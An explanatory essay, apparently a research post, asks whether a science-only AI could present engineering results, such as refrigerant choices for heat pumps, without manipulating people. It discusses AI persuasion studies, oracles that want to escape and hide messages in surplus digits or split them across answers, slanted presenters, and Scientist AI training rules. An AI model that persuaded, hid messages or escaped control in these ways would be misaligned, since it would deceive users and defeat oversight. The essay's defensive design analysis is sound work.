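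Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They estimate that the density of such claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had trained further.

When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. The newer GPT-4o's claims were 62% accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Requiring a science-only AI to state only true facts would therefore be good for its users, but might not make it much less persuasive.

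The 0.4 points measure only what personal data adds for a model that already has a lot of general knowledge about people, so they don't show that knowledge of people hardly matters. Even without that data, the model could adapt to everything its partner wrote. This may be part of the reason conversations were more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5.

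Those figures imply that the fixed messages still shifted opinion by about 7 points. A fixed message cannot adapt to its reader, so persuasion does not require knowing the individual. It may still require general knowledge of people, since the models that wrote the messages had plenty of it.

### AI against expert persuaders

The 2026 experiments compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. Participants held 18,978 text conversations, most about one of ten British policy questions, without being told whether their partner was human. The effects below are relative to those of a chat about a neutral topic.

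| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement afterwards was small enough to be due to chance.

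The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. These are correlations between group averages, and the limit changed both the length and the speed of the AI's responses. Something besides the number of claims probably matters too. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% rise, which implies a final average below five, yet the coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI,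 which made 12.

People also rated the limited AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for making them feel understood. So giving people more information appears both to persuade them more and to make them feel they have learned more. A developer who rewarded that feeling could easily train a system to produce the long, dense messages that persuade people best, even without intending to change anyone's mind.

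In a final experiment, the AI also persuaded people to donate more than human canvassers did. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

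### What this means for a science-only AI

If much of AI's persuasive power comes from the volume of facts it presents, restricting an AI to science would protect people less than supporters of the restriction hope. A science-only AI could still list 40 true advantages of propane in a second. To choose them, it would need only the information that lower bills and less warming count as advantages, which it already needs to compute the Pareto front.

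The same evidence weakens the objection to letting the system ask questions. If knowing about a particular householder makes a presenter only slightly more persuasive, letting it learn a few things about her to explain itself adds little risk. This applies more to facts about her, such as her age or current heating, than to a record of which wordings worked on earlier customers. The reward model that chose replies had learned from such a record, and it increased persuasion several times as much as personal details did.

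Developers can also directly limit how much an AI says. A rule that allows five claims and the same number of words for each gas requires no knowledge of the reader. It would not stop a presenter from choosing the five most flattering facts about propane, and the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. But the rule would remove the AI's advantage in volume, which is the advantage people are least able to match.

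All of these results come from language models trained on large amounts of human writing. Even the smallest model in the 2025 study was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody has tested a persuasive AI that lacks a model of people, so we can't tell from these experiments how much an AI's skill at choosing facts depends on having one. An AI trained only on science might produce 40 true claims about propane that would interest only chemists.

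The persuasion experiments also told the models which side to argue for. A presenter that asks an open question has no assigned side, and a large number of facts about all four gases might confuse people without moving them towards any one gas. Training could accidentally give the presenter a side if people give higher ratings when they finish with a clear favourite, because it would then score best by promoting whichever gas is easiest to like. A fairly simple test would be to train one presenter on clarity ratings and another on comprehension tests, then compare which gases their readers choose.

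Political persuasion may be a poor guide to decisions about refrigerants for other reasons too. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a householder may give closer attention to a decision about her own home. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), and few householders know much about refrigerants.

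When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about political opinions, which people can revise at any time, but less so about a heat pump, because a householder who orders one on the day of the conversation may have to live with it for 15 years.

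## Can people be asked without putting a human model in the scientific system?

In the persuasion experiments, one AI both supplied the facts and chose the words. Developers of a heat pump designer could separate those jobs, so that the system doing the engineering is not the one that knows about people. Or they could leave the knowledge where it is and take away the system's reasons to use it on anyone. That gives four designs:

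| Design | Where the human model is | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| People write the menus and forms, and the system fills in numbers | In the authors' heads, and frozen into the form | It suits only decisions that people foresaw |
| Human analysts explain the results to whoever decides | In the analysts | It is slow, and the analysts must understand the science |
| A separate AI presents the results | In the presenter | Somebody has to check the presenter |
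| The system may model people but has no stake in their response | In the scientific system | Most of it does not exist yet |

### Picking from a list that people wrote

If people have already tested a form, such as a patient decision aid, the system only has to supply the numbers. The system can still send a message through those numbers if it is free to choose the digits. A price of £5,000.3719 has four digits that no buyer needs, and they can carry about 13 bits of information, so the form should also specify how to round the numbers.

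In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) take this kind of restriction much further. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. They assume it is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of answers that people consider safe, so it cannot give the dangerous one. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or the names of four refrigerants.

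The oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer. Otherwise it could spread a harmful message over several answers that are harmless one at a time. Two oracles can also split a harmful message between them. Suppose developers trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. If they get half of the answer from each oracle and cannot score either half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can split into parts and check one at a time.

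By this standard, a filled-in form is a long message. If each of the sixteen entries in the heat pump table can be any three-digit number, the table can carry about 160 bits. The table is still much safer than free text, because people can check each number against a measurement.

The design also has trouble with questions whose answers change the outcome. If an oracle predicts which gas will be cheapest in five years, manufacturers may switch to that gas and make it the cheapest. Several answers could come true this way, so the oracle can choose among them. Leak rates are a better subject because predicting them doesn't change how much the pipes leak.

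The reward can also give an AI a reason to model people. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, people ask an oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. They fund its choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They can judge this subjectively. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that this works if the oracle is "sufficiently smart and knowledgeable about us and our future reactions". The list still limits what the oracle can say, but a subjective reward encourages it to predict people's judgments. A science-only AI would have to keep to questions whose answers can be scored with instruments, and people would have to add every new option to the list themselves.

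### Human analysts in between

Analysts can deal with options and harms that a form's designers did not foresee. Governments already rely on people in this role when they take scientific advice.

In a 2007 book, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them, while a science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular option. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out a range of options and their consequences, so people can choose according to their own values. Pielke also warned about stealth advocates, who claim to report only the science while pushing a policy they prefer.

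A science-only AI could know very little about people and still act as a pure scientist or an arbiter. An honest broker needs more, because somebody has to know which options people might want. Pielke thought a group with varied views usually fills this role better than one expert. A team with a fire officer and a climate scientist would be less likely to leave out propane's flammability or R-134a's 20-year warming figure.

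The IPCC goes further and gives the deciders a say in the wording. Its scientists write a long report and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, and the scientists check that every sentence still agrees with the full report. This process can catch an unclear or slanted sentence, and governments can't easily disown a text they have approved.

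But delegates can also remove true statements. At the 2014 meeting on ways to cut emissions, they took out charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, one of the report's lead authors, complained that they had also cut most of the draft text on international cooperation. The scientists' check prevents false additions but does much less to prevent omissions. If gas manufacturers and fire services had to agree on every line of a heat pump summary, each could strike out whatever hurt its case.

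Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired that 2014 assessment, and Martin Kowarsch proposed a different division of labour in 2015. They doubted that politicians can fix their goals first and leave experts to calculate the means, because people often revise a goal once they see what reaching it involves. Under their proposal, experts should act as mapmakers who chart several policy pathways and their side effects. Policymakers then choose a pathway or come back with new questions.

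One pathway for heat pumps might use propane and accept the cost of fire rules and installer training, while another might keep flammable gases out of homes and accept the high-pressure equipment needed to use carbon dioxide as the refrigerant. A science-only AI could calculate the consequences of both. The analysts would decide which pathways to map, and to do that they would need to know what values people hold.

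The remaining risk is that the system could mislead the analysts instead of the householder. If it is far more capable than they are, they have to take much of its work on trust. They are harder to mislead than the householder because they know the technical vocabulary and can order tests, but their analysis is slow. At two days per stop, the 80 stops in the earlier 10,000-step project would take 160 working days.

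### A separate AI presenter

An AI presenter could do the analysts' job in seconds. It would receive tables from the scientific system, find out what the householder already knows, and write the question. Developers could train it on comprehension tests without teaching the scientific system anything about readers.

A presenter that knows no engineering would have difficulty noticing slanted input. Suppose the scientific system reports a leak rate of 0.2% for propane when its own calculations give 1%. The presenter can check that the units match, that the probabilities add up to 100% and that every gas has a figure for the same period. The input could pass all these checks, and the presenter still couldn't tell that 0.2% is too low, or that a complete-looking table of three gases should have had four.

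A second scientific system would help. If each system independently slants 10% of its reports, both will slant the same report only 1% of the time. When only one does, comparing the two reports should reveal a discrepancy. But systems that learned from the same data may make the same errors, and then both could slant the same report as much as 10% of the time.

A presenter that knew some science would catch more. In practice it would know a lot, because an AI that learns about people from their writing also reads what they have written about propane. It would then have everything a persuader needs, and keeping the scientific system ignorant of people would not protect the householder from the presenter. The arrangement is still useful if the scientific system is far more capable than the presenter, since developers may find a weaker presenter easier to test.

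The presenter could also misuse an honest scientific system. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), which discusses oracles limited to one subject such as mathematics, warns that a larger AI might exploit their flaws to manipulate the user. A presenter could mislead the householder without any such flaw, by requesting R-134a's warming figure over 100 years and another gas's over 20, then reporting both accurately. Giving the householder the full table beside the explanation would make this harder.

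A well-intentioned design could also include a human model. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, study unintended changes to what people know or believe. Their robot gets an extra reward based on how well a person is likely to do after it finishes, given what she has been able to see. To estimate this, it can simulate her pursuing various goals she might have.

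In a simulated kitchen, the robot puts utensils and dishes back where the person expects them, and walks around a wet-floor sign instead of knocking it over. It also closes a cupboard of expired food, because she would eat the food without noticing that it had expired. She is better off, but the robot has hidden something true from her because of what it expected her to do. A presenter built this way might leave propane off a menu for the same reason. The method also doesn't directly penalize causing a false belief, only the bad results of one.

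### What leaks back

Separating the jobs achieves little if the scientific system learns about people anyway. It needs some of their answers, such as which gas to use, to finish designing the heat pump.

If every household sees the same form and picks one of four gases, each answer gives the system at most two bits of information, so 10,000 households give it at most 2.5 kilobytes. The system could learn how popular each gas is, but not which wording makes people more likely to choose it, because the wording never changed. That protection is lost if developers try several versions of the form and tell the system which households saw each one.

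Analysts leak more information when they write to the system in ordinary language. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 3,000-letter note could contain about 1,500 times as much as the choice of a gas. A remark such as "The residents are still upset about last year's fire" would be useful to a persuader. The analysts can send technical requests instead, such as "repeat this with twice the leak rate", though a long series of them would still reveal what worries people.

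If the presenter is an AI, the main danger comes from how the scientific system is trained. If developers reward the system whenever the presenter's questions go well, the system will learn to supply results that are easy to present attractively, with the presenter serving as a simulated person to practise on. Developers can avoid this by scoring the scientific system only against measurements.

None of these barriers affects what the system learned about people before anyone asked it a question. Scientific papers also contain knowledge of people, since researchers write them to convince reviewers. Developers would have to filter that knowledge out of the training data.

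### What data filtering can do

Recent research on filtering has mostly tried to remove dangerous technical knowledge. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from language models' training data. The models knew much less about the subject and kept their other abilities. They also withstood far more retraining on such material than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Anthropic reported the same year that filtering had lowered a model's scores on questions about weapons of mass destruction with little effect on other skills.

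In 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested filtering, using medicine as the test case. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents did less damage to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Filtering also worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because a more capable model might be expected to infer the missing knowledge more easily.

Knowledge of people would be much harder to remove than knowledge of biological weapons, which takes up a small part of what people write. Nearly every document shows how somebody addressed a reader. A thorough filter would leave mainly measurements, simulations and formal proofs, and nobody has shown that a general scientific AI can learn from those alone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also found that their models could use information missing from their training data when it appeared in the prompt. A science-only AI might likewise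 make good use of whatever its analysts accidentally reveal.

Two other experiments show how a model can acquire knowledge despite a filter on its training data. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it could then identify the city as Paris. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model that favoured owls generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls, although nothing in them referred to animals. This generally happened only when both models came from the same original model. Developers of a science-only AI should therefore be wary of training it on data from a general-purpose model that shares its origin.

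### Learning about people later

Filtering controls what a system knows when training ends. It does not address Shah's worry that a far more capable system seeking resources could learn about people afterwards, perhaps very quickly, and then act against them.

This requires the system to have goals and some evidence about people. Developers can limit the evidence by keeping the system off the internet, but the tasks they set, the units they use and the forms they ask it to fill in would still provide some. No one knows how much a vastly more capable system could infer from these.

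An audience member at Shah and Garrabrant's discussion suggested that a system that understood agents in general could attack whoever was running its sandbox without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents less frightening than reasoning about people, but still frightening. Shah thought that developers who leave out human models should probably leave out reasoning about agents too, but Garrabrant was unsure whether a system could solve very hard problems without it.

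Ignorance therefore protects least when a capable system is pursuing a goal. The remaining design is meant to ensure that the system doesn't seek anything from the people it answers.

### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody sees. With some small probability, an automatic program hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

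R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the program hides the answer and 0 if it does not, F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation. A manipulative answer can't earn more, because there is nobody to manipulate when the reward is available.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast company profits in this way. Suppose a company would earn 6 if no forecast were published. Once people have read a forecast, it instead earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle learns to answer 6, which is correct for the case where no forecast is published, but the company earns 7.8 once people read that answer. A forecast q that stayed true after publication would have to satisfy q = 4.2 + 0.6q, which gives 10.5.

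A warning should predict what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. A forecast of heat pump leaks, for example, should assume that nobody has read it and tightened the pipes.

Training the oracle takes many questions because it learns only from hidden answers. If the program hides 1% of them, the oracle needs on average 100 questions for each answer it can learn from, and someone must still find out the right answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Neither version can learn to write good explanations this way, because a good explanation is one that readers understand, and nobody reads the hidden ones.

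*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) offers a way to learn from readers while ignoring part of the effect on them. It uses the term "delicate" for parts of the world, such as a user's preferences, that are easy to manipulate and for which nobody can write a good reward. Developers train the system only on effects that do not pass through the delicate part. Suppose two explanations raise a householder's later satisfaction as follows, in invented units:

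| Explanation | By helping her choose a suitable heat pump | By making her care less about fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full figures | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "Nothing to worry about" | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Training on satisfaction would favour the second explanation, 4 to 2. If her preferences count as delicate, the full figures score higher, 2 to 1.

The developers would have to estimate how satisfied she would have been if her preferences had not changed, which nobody can observe. So they would need a causal model of people, even if the scientific system has none. The method also removes only the incentive to change her preferences, so an explanation could still change them by accident, and that change would not affect the training.

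### Consequence-invariant training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal of this kind, developing the "Scientist AI" further. The system's central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. It learns about people from a fixed set of records, and it should be able to forecast how readers will react to its own answers.

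The protection comes from a training rule that forbids rewarding a Predictor for what its released answers cause, or for what anyone expects them to cause. The rule covers the training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions. Suppose the Predictor says that 80% of readers will choose propane after a certain explanation, but the data support 55%. Training may correct that error, but it may not favour the Predictor because readers chose propane or were pleased. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plainer account from LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded, compares the Predictor to a network of theories that people can query.

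Developers may include what happened after release in later training data. Each new Predictor could therefore learn more about which explanations sway people, although nothing rewards it for swaying them. The rule also restricts the company. If managers keep whichever version sells the most heat pumps, they are selecting it for its consequences, even if the training code is correct.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, which requires the training process to treat certain equally likely futures alike. In one of their examples, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, and any probability between 25% and 75% that a Predictor forecasts for a step becomes the true probability. To pull the marker towards +3, a Predictor would forecast a 75% chance of a step right at both +1 and −1. But left and right are mirror images here, so under this requirement,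 a Predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of a step right at +1 must forecast a 75% chance of a step left at −1, which leaves only 25% for a step right. It therefore can't pull the marker to +3 from both sides of 0. It could still pull the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The data contain many differences between propane and R-1234yf, so there may be no way to swap the two gases that leaves everything else equally likely. In that case, the mathematical condition would not rule out a bias towards one gas, and the householder would have to rely on the plainer rule against rewarding consequences. Bengio and colleagues say that the exact relationship between the rule and the condition still needs work, and that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

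Training could also produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their main theorem limits the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Before training, a Predictor's settings are random. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among random ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is hard, and nobody can compute either directly.

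Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider harms that need many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor meant to check a mental-health chatbot lets it harm 100 users, and harming each user takes 100 wrong safety judgments. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration, and it fits refrigerants poorly. One wrong leak rate may be enough to mislead a householder, and a 1% chance of that is not small. The same wrong figure could also reach a million homes, so the errors would not be independent.

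### The program around the Predictor

A surrounding program, the Scaffold, decides what to release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a harm that the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause serious harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. This check depends on a good model of what people do with information, so keeping knowledge of people out of the system would weaken it. The check also relies on silence being the cautious option, which it would not be if someone asked whether their heat pump was leaking.

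The Scaffold also handles forecasts that affect their own outcome. It looks for one that stays true after release, such as the 10.5 in the profit example. If several do, it must choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

The Predictor only produces probabilities, so the Scaffold would have to write any question for a householder. It could obtain several draft explanations, use the Predictor to estimate how many readers would understand the leak risk after each, and choose the best. With the invented figures from the clarity example, it would pick the comparison with a household fridge, which 80% of readers understood. Changing the criterion to the share who choose propane might take one line of code, and the Scaffold would then pick "nothing to worry about". The Predictor would be equally honest in both cases. If someone audits the code, they could find that line more easily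 than a motive hidden in a neural network.

Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover such misuse, Scaffolds that act on their own, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, questions designed to trick the system, or interactions between several Predictors. People still have to choose which harms to guard against, a decision the researchers call very difficult. For example, a Scaffold that guards only against fires and poisonings would not stop an answer that leads to lasting pollution.

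Much of the system also remains to be built. The paper sets requirements for the program that labels the training data as fact or claim, but gives no finished algorithm. Developers would have to train the Predictor from scratch, because it is not supposed to start from an existing language model. The accuracy results hold only in the limit of ample data and computing power, and they assume that nobody has selected the data to bias the answers. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown whether such a Predictor could compete with ordinary AI systems.

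Developers could apply the same training rule to a science-only AI. The filter would limit what the AI learns about people, and the rule would remove one source of the goals that Shah's worry depends on. A system that only learns to match fixed measurements, as AlphaFold did, comes close to following the rule. An AI that designs heat pumps and is rewarded for how its prototypes perform in people's homes does not, so its developers would instead train a Predictor to forecast each design's performance and leave the search for a good design to a separate program whose objectives people can read.
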